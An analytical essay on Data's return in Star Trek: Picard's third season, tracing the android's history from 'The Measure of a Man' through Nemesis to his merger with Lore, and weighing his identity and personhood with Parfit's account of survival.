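# Star Trek: Picard's finale "The Last Generation" and Data as a mortal android

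## Who was Data before the final season?

"The Last Generation" is the tenth episode of the third season of *Star Trek: Picard* and the last of the series. Terry Matalas, the season's showrunner, wrote and directed it, and Paramount+ released it on 20 April 2023. *Picard* follows Jean-Luc Picard, once captain of the starship Enterprise, in his old age. Its makers first meant it to stand apart from *Star Trek: The Next Generation* (1987–1994), which followed his years in command. But for the third season Matalas wanted the old cast back at Picard's side, according to *Patrick Stewart*, a profile on the Emmys' website, and so the finale ends the whole Next Generation crew's story along with Picard's. Keith DeCandido (2023), in *All Good Things…*, called the season a retread of the older show and the ending "generally satisfying". In the finale, the main task of Data, the crew's android, is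 to fly the restored Enterprise-D into the heart of a giant ship belonging to the Borg, a collective of part-machine beings who absorb others into one shared mind.

Data had already died twice before the final season. The original Data, an officer in *The Next Generation*, died when an enemy ship exploded in the film *Star Trek: Nemesis* (2002). A second Data, running in a computer simulation, asked Picard to switch him off at the end of *Picard*'s first season in 2020. Whether a third Data could be the same character depends largely on what the first one was and what he wanted.

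### An android who wanted to be human

Noonien Soong, a disgraced roboticist, built Data in his own likeness on the remote colony of Omicron Theta. (Brent Spiner plays them both.) In 2336 the Crystalline Entity, a space creature that turns living things into energy, wiped out the colony while Data lay switched off. Two years later, a crew from Starfleet, the exploration and defence service of the United Federation of Planets, found him and switched him on. He went through Starfleet's academy like any other cadet and joined the Enterprise as second officer in 2364.

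Data is stronger than his crewmates and calculates far faster. He has no emotions, and much ordinary human behaviour puzzles him. In the first episode, "Encounter at Farpoint" (1987), he does not recognise the word "snoop". According to the fan encyclopedia Memory Alpha, he suggests that his designer may not have meant him to emulate that sort of behaviour. Once Picard explains the word, Data lists several synonyms. Later in the episode William Riker, the new first officer, asks whether Data considers himself superior to humans. Data replies that he is in many ways, "but I would gladly give it up to be human." Riker calls him Pinocchio, after the puppet who wanted to be a real boy.

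Taken strictly, the exchange is a little odd, because it is hard to see how an android with no feelings could do anything "gladly" or mind being an android. The writers never quite cleared this up, and the most sensible reading is that Data lacks joy, fear and anger but still has preferences, loyalties and a great deal of curiosity. The writers were also making up some of his other limits as they went along. In his *Star Trek* rewatch of "Datalore" (2011), DeCandido points out that the episode, about halfway through the first season, establishes that Data cannot use contractions, although he had been using them since the pilot.

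*Star Trek*'s creator, Gene Roddenberry, told Spiner that Data would become more and more like a human over the course of the series, until by the end he would be "very close, but still not quite there". Spiner said the writers went in that direction. The last episode of *The Next Generation*, "All Good Things..." (1994), fits the plan well enough. In a possible future 25 years on, Data is a famous physicist who holds the Lucasian Chair at Cambridge, and he is still an android. However, Roddenberry was talking about one television series, and he died in 1991, before any of the films featuring Data.

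### The hearing over whether Starfleet owned him

Data's legal standing comes from a single episode, "The Measure of a Man", which first aired on 13 February 1989. Its writer, Melinda Snodgrass, had been an attorney, and the script was her first television credit, according to *Taking Measure of "The Measure of a Man"* (2019), an anniversary piece on the official Star Trek site. The episode also introduced the officers' poker game, which later closes both *The Next Generation* and *Picard*.

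A Starfleet scientist named Bruce Maddox wants to move Data's memory into a computer, shut him down and take him apart to learn how to build more of him. Maddox promises to put everything back, but Data does not trust the procedure. He thinks that even if it worked, the facts in his memory might survive the transfer without the quality of the experiences. Lucas Introna (2003), in *The 'measure of a man' and the ethics of machines*, describes this as a fear of dying and waking up as somebody else. Data resigns from Starfleet to escape the order, but Maddox argues that he cannot resign because he is Starfleet's property.

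Philippa Louvois, the Starfleet legal officer for the region, at first agrees with Maddox, based on what Trekipedia's *The Measure of a Man* describes as a three-hundred-year-old law. Picard demands a formal hearing. Louvois has just opened her office and has no staff, so she appoints Picard to defend Data and Riker to argue against him. Riker doesn't believe the case he has to argue, but if he refuses, Louvois's first ruling stands.

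Riker prosecutes the case ruthlessly. He calls Data as his witness and asks him what he is. Data says he is an android, which the dictionary defines as "an automaton made to resemble a human being." Riker has him bend a steel bar, removes his forearm, and gets him to state that his builder was human. Then Riker reaches for a hidden switch and turns him off. He closes by turning his friendly joke from the first episode against Data, telling the court that "Pinocchio is broken" and his strings have been cut (TrekCore, *Episode Quotes*).

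As theatre this is devastating. As an argument it is weaker. Pattarawin Tipkrailash and Michael Clark (2019), in *The Trial of Commander Data*, set it out in steps:

1. Data is an android.
2. Humans create androids.
3. Humans own what they create.
4. So Starfleet owns Data.
5. So Starfleet may dismantle and study him as it pleases.

They mainly object to the last step. The Louvre owns the Mona Lisa, but that does not entitle it to do whatever it likes with the painting. So even if Data were an unfeeling machine and Starfleet's lawful property, Maddox would need a further reason to take him apart. The fourth step also looks weak, since Soong built Data and Starfleet merely found him.

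Picard disputes the third step. In the early script that Introna used, he concedes that Data is a machine built by a human, then asks why either fact should settle the matter, since parents make children out of their own DNA and do not own them. His best argument comes from a conversation during the recess with Guinan, who runs the ship's bar. She remarks that many worlds have kept "disposable creatures" to do their dirty work, and Picard realises that the dispute is really about slavery.

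Back in court, Picard asks Data about the belongings he packed when he thought he was leaving the ship. One is a hologram of Tasha Yar, a dead crewmate. Data explains that she was "special to me" and that they had been intimate. Picard then questions Maddox, who defines sentience as intelligence, self-awareness and consciousness. Picard shows that Data has the first two. For the third, he asks whether anyone in the room can measure it, and nobody can. Maddox plans to build hundreds of Datas or more. Picard argues that one Data is a curiosity but a large number would be a race, and that if they were conscious even to the smallest degree, Starfleet would be manufacturing slaves.

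Louvois rules for Data on narrow grounds. She accepts that he is a machine but denies that he is Starfleet's property. Trekkie Feminist's *The Measure of a Man* quotes her answer on whether he has a soul: "I don't know that he has. I don't know that I have." She rules that he must be free to explore that question himself, and therefore free to choose. Data promptly refuses Maddox's procedure but offers to help with the research once Maddox knows more.

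Louvois did not declare Data a person, though her ruling is easy to remember that way. She did not find that he was conscious, or even sentient by Maddox's definition. Tipkrailash and Clark read the decision as a judge erring on the side of caution, given how much harm the opposite mistake could do. That seems right, but it also makes the ruling a weak basis for a precedent. In his *Star Trek* rewatch, DeCandido (2011) considers the episode one of the franchise's best, but notes that neither advocate gets to cross-examine the other's witness and that Riker never makes a closing argument.

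The ruling evidently protected only Data. About a year later, in "The Offspring" (1990), he builds an android daughter, Lal, and an admiral decides to take her away for study. The *Star Trek* rewatch of "The Offspring" (2012) recounts that Lal goes to the ship's counsellor because she feels fear, which her father has never felt. The admiral orders Data to hand her over, and Picard countermands the order. Lal's brain fails soon afterwards, and Data adds her memories to his own.

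Introna's more basic objection is that the court only asks how closely Data resembles a human. It tests for intelligence, self-awareness and consciousness, which humans already know they have, so humans set a test they always pass. He also spells out a contradiction that Picard had hinted at. Starfleet had treated Data as a colleague for years, giving him a rank, holding him responsible for his duties and decorating him for gallantry, which nobody would do for the ship's computer. It treated him as equipment only when he refused an order. Introna sees the start of a better approach in the last step of Picard's defence, where Picard argues that humans will be judged as a species by how they treat the beings they make, and that if those beings are expendable, perhaps humans are too. Introna wants to extend this idea to an ethics that includes even stones, which is further than many readers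 will go. Data is also an awkward example for his argument, because Data had chosen to measure himself against humans.

### Lore and the emotion chip

Before Data, Soong built Lore, an android of the same design. In "Datalore" (1988), the Enterprise crew return to Omicron Theta, find Lore in pieces and reassemble him. Unlike Data, his younger brother, Lore has emotions, and he despises humans. He had lured the Crystalline Entity to the colony just before the colonists had him dismantled. He tries to lure it to the Enterprise too, but Wesley Crusher, the ship doctor's teenage son, beams him into space.

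Lore tells Data that Data is the less perfect of the two. Soong, who turns out to be alive, later says this was a lie and that the brothers differ only in some of their programming. If Soong is right, Data, the kindest member of the crew, has nearly the same hardware as Lore, a mass murderer.

Data and Lore meet again in "Brothers" (1990). Soong activates a homing command hidden in Data's brain, which forces Data to seize control of the Enterprise and fly it to him, even though Louvois had ruled the year before that Data was free to choose. Soong is dying and wants to give Data a chip that will let him feel emotions. Lore, who has picked up the same signal, steals the chip and fatally injures Soong.

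Lore next appears in the two-part story "Descent" (1993), leading a group of Borg whom he plans to turn into fully artificial beings. He uses the stolen chip to control Data and make him help. Data breaks free, deactivates his brother, and keeps the damaged chip but does not install it.

In "Inheritance" (1993), Data meets Juliana, Soong's former wife, who believes she is human but is actually an android. Soong built her after the real Juliana died, gave her his wife's memories, and programmed her to die after a long life. Data discovers this and decides not to tell her. *Star Trek* had therefore introduced a Soong android with a natural lifespan thirty years before *Picard* returned to the idea, though Juliana did not choose to have one.

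Data finally installs the emotion chip in the film *Star Trek Generations* (1994). The full range of emotion hits him at once, and he struggles to master it. By *Star Trek: First Contact* (1996), he has complete control and can deactivate the chip when feelings would interfere with his work. Being able to turn off his fear before a battle leaves him about where Roddenberry wanted him, very close to human but not quite there.

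### The copy and the death

In *Star Trek: Nemesis*, the crew find another of Soong's androids, a simple prototype called B-4. Data decides to copy his core memories into B-4. Geordi La Forge, the chief engineer and Data's closest friend, helps reluctantly because he worries that B-4 will just become an exact duplicate of Data.

Thirteen years earlier, Data had gone to court to avoid having his memories moved into another machine. Maddox meant to take him apart, while the copying in *Nemesis* leaves him whole, so Data himself loses nothing if something fails to carry over. But his objection was about what a transfer can hold, and it applies equally to B-4. If Data was right in 1989, B-4 received a record of what had happened to Data and perhaps not much of what it had been like.

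At the climax, Picard is stranded aboard an enemy ship that is about to kill everyone on the Enterprise. Data crosses over, uses the only device they have to beam him to safety, and destroys the ship while still on board.

Afterwards Picard tries to explain to B-4 what sort of man Data was, and B-4 objects that his brother was not human. In a passage that Tipkrailash and Clark quote, Picard answers, "No, he wasn't," and adds that Data's curiosity about human nature let the rest of them see the best in themselves. The film ends with B-4 stumbling through a line of a song that Data had sung at Riker's wedding, a hint that something of Data might survive in him. This gave Picard little comfort. *Regrets, I've Had a Few* (2020), a review of *Picard*'s first season, observes that Data should have outlived the Enterprise's senior officers by centuries. When that season opens, Picard has been mourning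 him for twenty years.

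## How does Data return, and is the merged android still Data?

Terry Matalas could hardly stage a *Next Generation* reunion without Data, but Data had died twice. "You can't just bring him magically back to life," he told Collider. He saw unfinished stories in the backup Data had left in B-4 and in Lore, whom nobody had properly dealt with. So Matalas proposed one last android, almost perfectly human, who would look like Brent Spiner at his present age and contain both Data and Lore, like Jekyll and Hyde.

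Matalas expected Spiner to turn this down, but Spiner liked it, and Matalas credits him with some of the story's best moments. Spiner remembers more of a struggle. He told Ryan Britt, in *21 Years Later, Brent Spiner Helped Reboot Data For Star Trek Canon*, that he was "dubious, at first" and that he and the writers went back and forth until everyone was satisfied. He also admitted to SciFi Vision that he came back mostly because he didn't want to sit at home while his friends were having a good time. Bringing Data back took three episodes.

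### What Altan Soong built

In the third season, a faction of the shapeshifting Changelings has infiltrated Starfleet. Their captain, Vadic, is hunting Jack Crusher, the son of Picard and the Enterprise's former doctor, Beverly Crusher. Picard and his friends are on the run aboard the starship Titan. In the sixth episode, "The Bounty", Riker and two colleagues break into Daystrom Station, where Starfleet keeps its most secret technology, to find out what Vadic stole there.

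The station's security system confronts them with holograms of a crow and the villain from Data's old Sherlock Holmes games, and with stray notes of "Pop Goes the Weasel". Riker recognises the tune as the one Data was struggling to whistle when they first met. He whistles the end of it and the vault opens. Inside is an android that looks like Data as an old man.

In a recorded log, Altan Soong, the son of Data's maker, explains that the android is a golem, a synthetic body close to human, like the one Picard has lived in since his own body died at the end of season one. Soong combined parts of Lal, B-4 and Lore with a "great deal" of Data (quoted in TrekNews's *Star Trek* review) and something of himself, and he designed the body to age. He believed that evolution works by addition, and he hoped that from this mixture "something, someone, will rise to be the best of us" (quoted by TrekCore).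 But he died before he could integrate the personalities, according to StarTrek.com's *RECAP* of the episode, and they remained at odds. Starfleet then took over his unfinished work.

On the Titan, La Forge switches the android on. It recognises him and Picard in Data's voice, then speaks as Lore, B-4 and Soong. Lal never speaks, which disappointed DeCandido in his review for Reactor. In the next episode, "Dominion", La Forge finds only two full personalities, Data and Lore. B-4 and Soong are just memory files, and nobody mentions Lal. DeCandido (2023) pointed out this discrepancy between the episodes in *Perfect Monsters*. In "Surrender", the episode after that, the android says he is Data but also Lore, B-4 and everything else Soong programmed into him.

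These accounts can be reconciled, but only barely. The android might hold B-4 and Soong as records it can voice rather than as separate minds. Lal might exist only as part of Data, who added her memories to his own when she died. More likely, the writers simplified the android once they needed a fight between two brothers.

A partition in the android's brain keeps Data and his brother Lore apart. In "Dominion", Picard asks whether La Forge can free Data by erasing Lore. La Forge thinks the brain is too complex for that, and he fears that if he lowers the partition and Lore wins, they will lose Data for good. But the partition doesn't stop Lore from getting into the ship's systems while the crew are springing a trap on Vadic, and he drops the force fields holding her and her soldiers.

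La Forge pleads with Data to fight back. He says that knowing Data made him a better man, father and friend, that Data's death broke him, and that the memory of Data repaired him. Data eventually regains control, but too late to stop Vadic from capturing the bridge. DeCandido called Lore's takeover a contrivance to delay the climax, with three episodes still to fill. He has a point, though La Forge's speech sets up a contest decided by memories.

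### The contest with Lore

At the start of "Surrender", Vadic controls the Titan. She kills one of the bridge crew and threatens to kill more unless Jack gives himself up. Only Data can break her lock on the ship's systems in time. Picard suggests lowering the partition and letting Data erase Lore, but La Forge warns that Data's ethical subroutines forbid him to take a life, a restriction Lore does not have. With no better plan, La Forge lowers the partition anyway, knowing that he cannot undo it.

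The brothers face each other in an empty white space inside the android's mind, where Data's memories appear as objects. According to Memory Alpha, Data first finds himself holding the cap and pipe he used when playing Sherlock Holmes. Lore dismisses them as trinkets and says the only sensible measure of a life's success is power and conquest. Data answers that memories are the only sensible measure of a life's worth. Lore complains that he was alone while Data had all the love in the galaxy and couldn't feel enough to enjoy it. He takes the pipe, and Data begins to flicker. Lore says one life form is replacing another: "Evolution, my dear Watson."

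Soong thought of evolution as adding to what came before, whereas Lore thinks of it as getting rid of it, and for a while Lore seems to be right. He takes a tricorder, a hand-held scanner, from Data, who is struggling to concentrate, and tells Data that he is losing his existence. Data produces the hologram of Tasha Yar that helped win his case in court. He admits that he is powerless to stop Lore, who takes the hologram and tosses it aside.

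Data then starts giving his memories to Lore. He hands over the playing cards from the officers' poker games, and a puzzled Lore asks why. "Because you have had nothing, and I have had everything," Data says. Outside, La Forge watches a monitor as the red of Lore's mind spreads over the blue of Data's, which looks like surrender to Picard.

The last memory is Spot, Data's cat. Data says this simple creature taught him to love, and calls Spot the best of him and the last of him. Lore takes the cat from his arms, and Data disappears. La Forge, in tears, tells the others that Data is gone.

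But Lore, still holding Spot, begins to flicker too, and Data returns. Data has worked out that Lore was lying when he called the memories worthless. Lore wanted them as trophies because they mattered to Data, and he could not resist taking them. By taking the memories that made Data who he was, Lore has become Data. The brothers embrace and say goodbye, and Lore fades away.

Taking Data's memories would not obviously turn Lore into Data, and the episode offers little beyond Data's own account of why the trap works. A fuller explanation is possible. Lore has spent much of his existence in pieces or switched off, and he complains about how little he got out of the rest. Soong also put a great deal of Data into this android. Once Lore has absorbed all of it, most of the combined mind is Data's, including his habit of caring about people and cats, and too little of Lore remains to possess those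 memories as a separate person.

### Four versions of Data

The merged android is the latest stage in a rather tangled history. The dates are mostly Britt's:

- Original Data: dies in 2379 destroying the *Scimitar*, the enemy ship in *Nemesis*.
- B-4 backup: shortly before his death, Data copies his core memories into B-4.
- Simulated Data: runs in a computer until 2399, when Picard switches him off at his own request.
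- Merged android: wakes aboard the Titan in 2401.

Sources disagree about where the simulated Data came from. StarTrek.com's *RECAP* (2023) of "Dominion" traces him to the memories in B-4. /Film's *One Star Trek*, an article about Spiner's performance, traces him to a scientist who rebuilt Data's brain from particles of his exploded body. DeCandido traces the merged android to the B-4 backup as well. If so, the android and the simulated Data are two branches from the same original, and the android is not a continuation of the simulated Data. The android also speaks of them as separate, telling Picard that the version who wanted to die is "resting peacefully".

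When La Forge wakes him in "Dominion", Data notices that he is no longer on the *Enterprise* or the *Scimitar*. But a copy made before his last mission should not remember boarding the *Scimitar*, and the simulated Data could not remember dying there. Soong may have had a later source for Data's memories, but a mistake by the writers seems more likely.

### Is he still Data?

Spiner's simplest answer is that Data never died, because he isn't human. Spiner told Britt that Data's survival was like saving the hard drive from a computer that had exploded. On this view, Data's memories are his essence, so whoever has them is Data.

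*Picard* already treats its hero as the same person in a new body. His original body lies in a stasis pod on Vadic's ship, and StarTrek.com's *RECAP* of "Surrender" calls it his "former shell". His friends have no doubt that the man in the golem is Picard, so it would be unfair to hold Data to a stricter standard.

Still, memories alone can't be enough. B-4 remained B-4 after receiving Data's memories in *Nemesis*, as Data remained himself after taking in Lal's. As DeCandido notes, Data has also carried the journals of the Omicron Theta colonists all along without becoming a colonist.

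The philosopher Derek Parfit's *Personal Identity* (1971) defines "q-memory", a wider concept that includes ordinary memory. Someone q-remembers an experience if they have a belief about it that seems like a memory, if somebody really had the experience, and if the belief depends on the experience in the way a memory normally would. That somebody could be another person, so people who knew they had such memories would have to ask whose they were. Lore could therefore have held Spot and simply thought, correctly, that his brother had loved this cat.

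Lore, then, needs more than Data's memories to become Data. Parfit counts intentions and lasting character traits among the direct connections that matter in survival. Spiner also had to rely on the brothers' different intentions to keep them separate when he played the scene, according to an interview quoted by /Film. The brothers wore identical costumes and makeup, and at times he left the frame as one and re-entered from the opposite side as the other, without a cut.

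By that test, the android who wakes up is largely Data. He immediately starts helping Picard and tells La Forge that his gratitude for their friendship will never change. But he also jokes, uses contractions and says that he can feel. La Forge introduces him to the others as "the newest version of a very old friend".

Spiner also called the merged android "a new character in a sense", while insisting that "we are our memories". The two claims are consistent because Lore's memories are on the hard drive too. If memories make the person, someone who has both brothers' memories can't be exactly the same person as either.

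### What a merger keeps and destroys

In his paper, Parfit imagines a nearly identical case, in which two people's bodies grow into one while they are unconscious. The one person who wakes up can q-remember both lives. The two people's memories can all survive, but some of their character must be lost.

Compatible traits can coexist. If someone who likes Palladio and plans to visit Venice fuses with someone who likes Giotto and plans to visit Padua, the resulting person will want to make both trips. Opposed traits of equal strength can cancel out. A Labour voter who hates red hair, fused with a Conservative voter who loves it, becomes a floating voter who is indifferent to red hair. If one of two opposed traits is stronger, it survives in a weaker form.

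Data's loyalty and Lore's sarcasm are compatible, and the new android seems to have both. DeCandido, in *Consequences that Haven't Happened Yet* (2023), describes him as a new being with Data's compassion and Lore's "snottiness", which he compares to the male lead of every recent action film. But Data's devotion to humans conflicts with Lore's contempt for them. If the two attitudes had been equally strong, the new android would have remembered his friends without caring about them. Instead, he is fonder of them than ever, so either Data's side was much stronger or the merger was never even.

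Parfit accepts that some people would see fusion as a kind of death, but he gives two reasons to resist that view. Only the very self-satisfied would think of losing some of their characteristics as death, and many people welcome treatments that change them. People could also choose a partner for fusion as carefully as they choose a spouse, perhaps after a trial. He concludes that fusion is neither clearly survival nor clearly a failure to survive, because what matters in survival comes in degrees.

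Data survives to a high degree because he keeps his memories and most of his character. Lore does much worse, and neither of Parfit's reassurances helps him. He loses the hatred and ambition that drove him, and he never agreed to fuse with anyone, since he thought he was consuming his brother.

Parfit's argument also helps explain Data's two branches. He discusses a man whose brain surgeons divide between two bodies, and argues that the man's relation to each resulting person contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, even though he can't be identical to both. Similarly, the original Data could survive as both the simulated Data and the merged android without those two being the same person. It seems better to describe them this way than to ask which one is the real Data.

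### What happened to Lore?

Spiner doesn't think Lore is dead. "He's just been absorbed by Data," he said in an interview quoted in Redshirts Always Die's *Brent Spiner talks about Data's new dark side*. He thinks Data now has many of Lore's qualities, and that if the story went on, it would be "inconceivable" for the dark side not to surface occasionally. He was careful not to promise that this would happen in season three.

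The two fullest accounts of the episode differ on what the monitor in La Forge's control room shows, so it doesn't settle whether the merged android is still Data. In StarTrek.com's *RECAP*, Lore's red turns violet, which suggests a blend. According to Memory Alpha, Data's blue completely overwrites the red, which suggests that Lore lost.

Data doesn't persuade Lore, who briefly admires Spot but never changes his mind about power or humans. Lore is frightened and confused when he realises what has happened.

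There is a better case that Data completes Lore. Lore resented Data for receiving all the love, and he ends up as part of someone with a table full of old friends. When Data tells him "you have had nothing", it sounds like pity as well as tactics. But the person who enjoys those friends calls himself Data. Lore, with his own aims and sense of who he was, is gone because his brother deceived him. That is close to killing him, even if parts of him live on. The ethical subroutines that worried La Forge apparently allow it, perhaps because Lore took Data's memories himself. It would have been interesting to hear what Data thought about this, but the episode moves straight on to retaking the ship.

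### The charge of fan service

Several critics objected to Data's return and his contest with Lore. The Spool's *Star Trek* recap of "The Bounty" complained that Data's return "for some godforsaken reason" undid two meaningful endings, his sacrifice in *Nemesis* and his request to die in season one. *Fan Collective Unimatrix 47*, a review on GameIndustry, wondered how often the writers would resurrect him and thought Lore deserved a less hurried exit. The Spool's *Star Trek* recap of "Surrender" called the contest "false jeopardy", since nobody could believe Lore would win. DeCandido described it as "pure fan service and also pure actor service", though he admired the result.

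The first complaint is the most serious. Matalas brought Data back because he wanted a reunion, and a death means less when writers can reverse it for that reason. The earlier deaths technically still stand because the returning Data came from a separate copy, but viewers had already said goodbye to the character twice, and few were keeping track of the copies.

In the season's defence, the android fits its theme of inheritance. In "The Bounty", Picard learns that Jack seems to have inherited his brain disease, and Jack later realises that he may have got his courage from his father too. La Forge sees his own stubbornness in his daughter Sidney. TrekCore admired how closely Soong's project matches these family stories, although Soong, unlike a parent, could choose what to pass on and could have left out Lore, a mass murderer. /Film's *Star Trek* review found the contest between Data and Lore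 "rushed and a little thin", but it found the new body easier to accept than Data's revival in season one because the writers had taken the time to explain it.

The pipe, the cards and the cat are there to please long-standing fans, but they also serve a purpose in the contest. Data wins by the worth of his memories, so the story has to show some of them, and these are the ones the audience shares. Viewers who don't already know Spot will probably not see why these memories matter so much.

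## What does the finale show of Data's feelings and his standing as a person?

Matalas had two episodes left after Data regained control of his body. In the ninth, "Võx", the Borg use a change they made to Picard's DNA when they captured him years earlier. Their Changeling allies have hidden the altered sequence in Starfleet's transporters, which beam people from place to place, and everyone who has used one now carries it. While Starfleet's ships are gathered near Earth for an anniversary, the Borg activate the sequence and take control of the officers under 25 and, through them, the fleet. Jack Crusher, who inherited the DNA from his father, goes to face the Borg Queen and becomes the voice that transmits her commands.

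The old crew have one ship the Borg can't control, the Enterprise-D, which is too old to be on the fleet's network. It crashed in *Generations*, and La Forge has spent two decades rebuilding it.

### The flight into the Borg ship

In "The Last Generation", Data scans the solar system, and the crew find a Borg cube hidden in Jupiter's Great Red Spot. He reports that it is only 36 per cent operational, but TrekCore points out that a *Next Generation* character once calculated that a Borg ship could keep working with 78 per cent of it out of action.

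Picard, Riker and Worf, the crew's Klingon warrior, beam over to find Jack and the beacon that carries the Borg signal. La Forge takes command of the Enterprise, and Data, Beverly Crusher and Deanna Troi stay with him. Troi, the ship's counsellor and Riker's wife, can sense other people's emotions. According to the *Star Trek* review on the blog Musings of a Middle Aged Geek, Data says he hates the Borg, and Crusher replies that she does too, but the ship needs his skills.

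Riker and Worf locate the beacon at the centre of the cube and send its position. La Forge doesn't believe anyone could steer a starship through to it, not even his daughter Sidney, the Titan's pilot. Data agrees that the odds are terrible, but he has a gut feeling that he can do it. According to Women at Warp's *Picard Recap*, La Forge takes some convincing before he lets Data try. Data flies the Enterprise through tight turns, grinning and shooting, while Troi senses that he is enjoying himself.

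Data's part in the victory is getting the ship to the beacon, and the others do the rest. La Forge realises that destroying the beacon will destroy the cube and everyone aboard, and he looks to Crusher, whose son Jack is on the cube. She nods in tears, he gives the order, and she fires, leaving the boarding party about a minute to live. Inside the cube, Picard has plugged himself into the Borg's shared mind to reach Jack, and persuades him to leave it. Then Troi feels Riker's silent goodbye, works out where he is, takes the helm and flies close enough to beam all four men out. The cube explodes, and the young officers come to their senses.

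The Musings review finds it ironic that Picard frees his son Jack by entering his mind through a Borg link, since Data rescued Picard that way in "The Best of Both Worlds" (1990). Data performed his most famous act of heroism in *Nemesis*, when he decided alone to blow up an enemy ship with himself aboard. In the finale he brings his friends to the point where someone has to make a similar decision, and Crusher makes it.

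In Daily Star Trek News' *Terry Matalas' SPOILERY Reminiscences* (2023), Matalas said he wanted every character to help save the day and to have a "goosebumps moment". He also wanted viewers to fear for the crew, though he never planned to kill any of them. "I don't know if I have it in me to kill my childhood heroes," he told TV Guide in its *Star Trek* interview.

### What the gut feeling does

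Data had wanted a gut feeling for a long time. In "The Defector" (1990), La Forge tells him he has a gut feeling that they should listen to a man who claims to be defecting. Data concludes that people fill in the missing pieces of a puzzle with their own personality, so their answer rests on instinct as well as fact. He asks what someone without instinct should do, but they are interrupted before La Forge can answer. TrekCore also notes that Data wishes for a gut instinct in "Data's Day" (1991). In the finale, Data gets an answer to the question he asked La Forge, his best friend, more than thirty years earlier.

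Data's gut feeling matters before the flight into the cube, when he offers to go and La Forge has to weigh his own judgement as an engineer against a friend's hunch. Data's calculations give him no reason to volunteer, since they show that he will probably fail. His success is a lovely payoff, but it doesn't show that emotion makes him a better pilot, because he can still calculate at enormous speed and that alone could get the ship through.

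La Forge doesn't really need to believe in Data's hunch. The fleet is about to fire on Earth's cities and nobody has a better plan, so even a small chance is worth taking. The hunch alone might not justify risking the Earth, because if a hunch is partly personality, some of Data's may now come from Lore.

"Surrender" contains a better example of emotion improving Data's thinking, because he notices a gap he might once have missed and isn't relying on luck. When the reunited crew review what they know about the Changelings' plans, he points out that all of it is factual and leaves out an "emotional truth" (Memory Alpha). Troi agrees because she has sensed an overwhelming darkness on the ship, and her work with Jack then uncovers the Borg.

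Data's hatred of the Borg doesn't help him in the finale. In *First Contact*, he could switch off his feelings when he had to fight the Borg. In the finale, he says he hates them and gets on with the job, much as Crusher does.

### Counselling, a limerick and a card game

When Data first wakes after the merger, his feelings are mostly pleasant. La Forge asks how he feels, and Data answers that he does feel. He uses a contraction, denies it with another contraction, and lets La Forge work out that he is joking. He tells Riker that he is mostly himself, with some "computational joie de vivre".

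Data is having a harder time in the finale's epilogue. He sees Troi for counselling as his moods swing between joy and melancholy, and he recently cried when he saw an ensign feeding his cat. According to StarTrek.com's *RECAP*, he hadn't expected being human to be as difficult as wanting to be human. The sessions run well over time, and Troi is worn out. TrekMovie's *Recap/Review* describes her planning a much-needed holiday while she counsels him.

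The scene is funny because Data examines his every new mood as thoroughly as he once examined the word "snoop", which he puzzled over before reciting its synonyms. The joke is a little hard on him, since he is struggling and Troi, his counsellor, would rather be at the beach. But she is also treating him like any other exhausting patient. When Riker asks how he is, Data shrugs and says, "I'm… okay," which TrekCore thought summed up his state very well.

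Spiner said of Data, "Right now I think he's still not comfortable with being human," in an interview quoted in Looper's *Star Trek* article, and he would like to explore that if Data returned. Matalas described the season to TV Guide as the end of Data's journey and of Roddenberry's vision for him. Roddenberry had meant Data to stop just short of human, and the counselling scene fits that intention well, because Data has emotions but still has to study how to live with them.

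In the last scenes, set a year later in a bar, La Forge prompts Data to make a toast, and Data begins a limerick about a young lady from Venus. He first tried to tell it in "The Naked Now" (1987), when an infection was making the crew behave as if drunk. He doesn't finish it this time either, and Picard takes over with a passage from *Julius Caesar*. The writers had given Patrick Stewart a different speech, about a shipwrecked captain who realises that his crew were his home. Matalas told Fandom that Stewart liked the speech but didn't feel he could do it justice, and asked for the Shakespeare.

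Then they play poker. Matalas let the actors play cards for 45 minutes while the camera circled the table, and he told Collider that, apart from the last line, "none of that's acting." So it is hard to say how much of the pleasure on screen is Data's and how much is Spiner's. *Picard* opened in 2020 with Picard playing poker against Data in a dream. In the finale, Data is really there, laughing with everyone else, and nobody asks him to explain what he feels.

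### Could Data love before he could feel?

During his contest with Lore, Data credits Spot with teaching him to love, which suggests he could already feel. Yet when he wakes up afterwards, he announces that he can feel now, as if for the first time.

The original Data had an emotion chip from *Generations* onwards, and he had already wept in that film when he and Troi found Spot alive in the wreckage of the Enterprise. He copied his memories into B-4 years later, so the merged android should remember it. The chip doesn't fully explain how Data learned to love, because he had looked after Spot for years before he installed it, and he credits the cat rather than the chip.

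A better answer is that Data's love began as care. He fed the cat, worried about its welfare and arranged his life around it, and at some point this counted as love, whether or not he felt any warmth. His constant gratitude to La Forge seems similar. On this reading, Data already had his attachments before the merger, and the merger made them pleasant, painful and occasionally embarrassing.

This also preserves the old series' idea that Data was worthy of his friends' love before he had a nearly human body. If he already loved them, his feelings now make him both happier and more miserable, but no more worthy of their friendship. Otherwise, they had spent years loving something that couldn't love them back, and Lore was right to call their love a waste.

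### The security system with a seat at the table

Starfleet's treatment of the android is much harder to reconcile with its treatment of Data. A Starfleet court had ruled that Data was not property. More than thirty years later, Starfleet was keeping the android, who had Data's memories, locked in a vault and using him as part of its security system when Riker's team found him. Memory Alpha gives his official designation as Daystrom Android M-5-10.

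Starfleet had some reason to confine the android, because Lore was in there too and letting him walk free would have been reckless. But locking up a dangerous person is different from putting him to work. The old ruling also covered only Data, and Starfleet's lawyers could have argued that the android was someone else, though none of the characters raises the point.

His friends have mixed motives too. La Forge plainly loves Data, but he lowers the partition because the Titan needs an artificial intelligence capable of trillions of operations a second. After the merger, Data is reasonably angry, and he jokingly introduces himself to the whole ship as its "friendly, positronic, pissed-off security system".

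Within hours Data is wearing his old uniform colour and sitting at the conference table, and the crew never question that he belongs there. In the finale, La Forge trusts his judgement with everyone's lives, and Troi treats his distress as real. The *RECAP* reports that Starfleet pardons the former Enterprise crew for commandeering the Titan. If the pardon includes Data, it implies that Starfleet also regards him as someone who can break the law and answer for it, since equipment would not need a pardon.

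The season therefore assumes that Data is a person and never argues for it. This approach has some merit, since Data shouldn't have to win the same court case every time he gets a new body, and showing him among friends may persuade viewers better than another speech would. But the writers reopened the question when they put him in the vault. They never explain who authorised that, whether Starfleet has given up its claim to the body, or what would happen to an android without famous friends.

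TrekCore notes that Troi can now sense Data's emotions, which it attributes to his organic new body. The finale uses this for a joke during the flight, but it is also better evidence than anyone had at the original hearing in the 1989 episode, where nobody could tell the court how to measure consciousness. A witness who could feel Data's enjoyment directly would have helped Picard's defence greatly. Sensing emotions would still be a poor test to apply to everyone, because it might fail an android who cared about others without feeling anything, as Data apparently once did.

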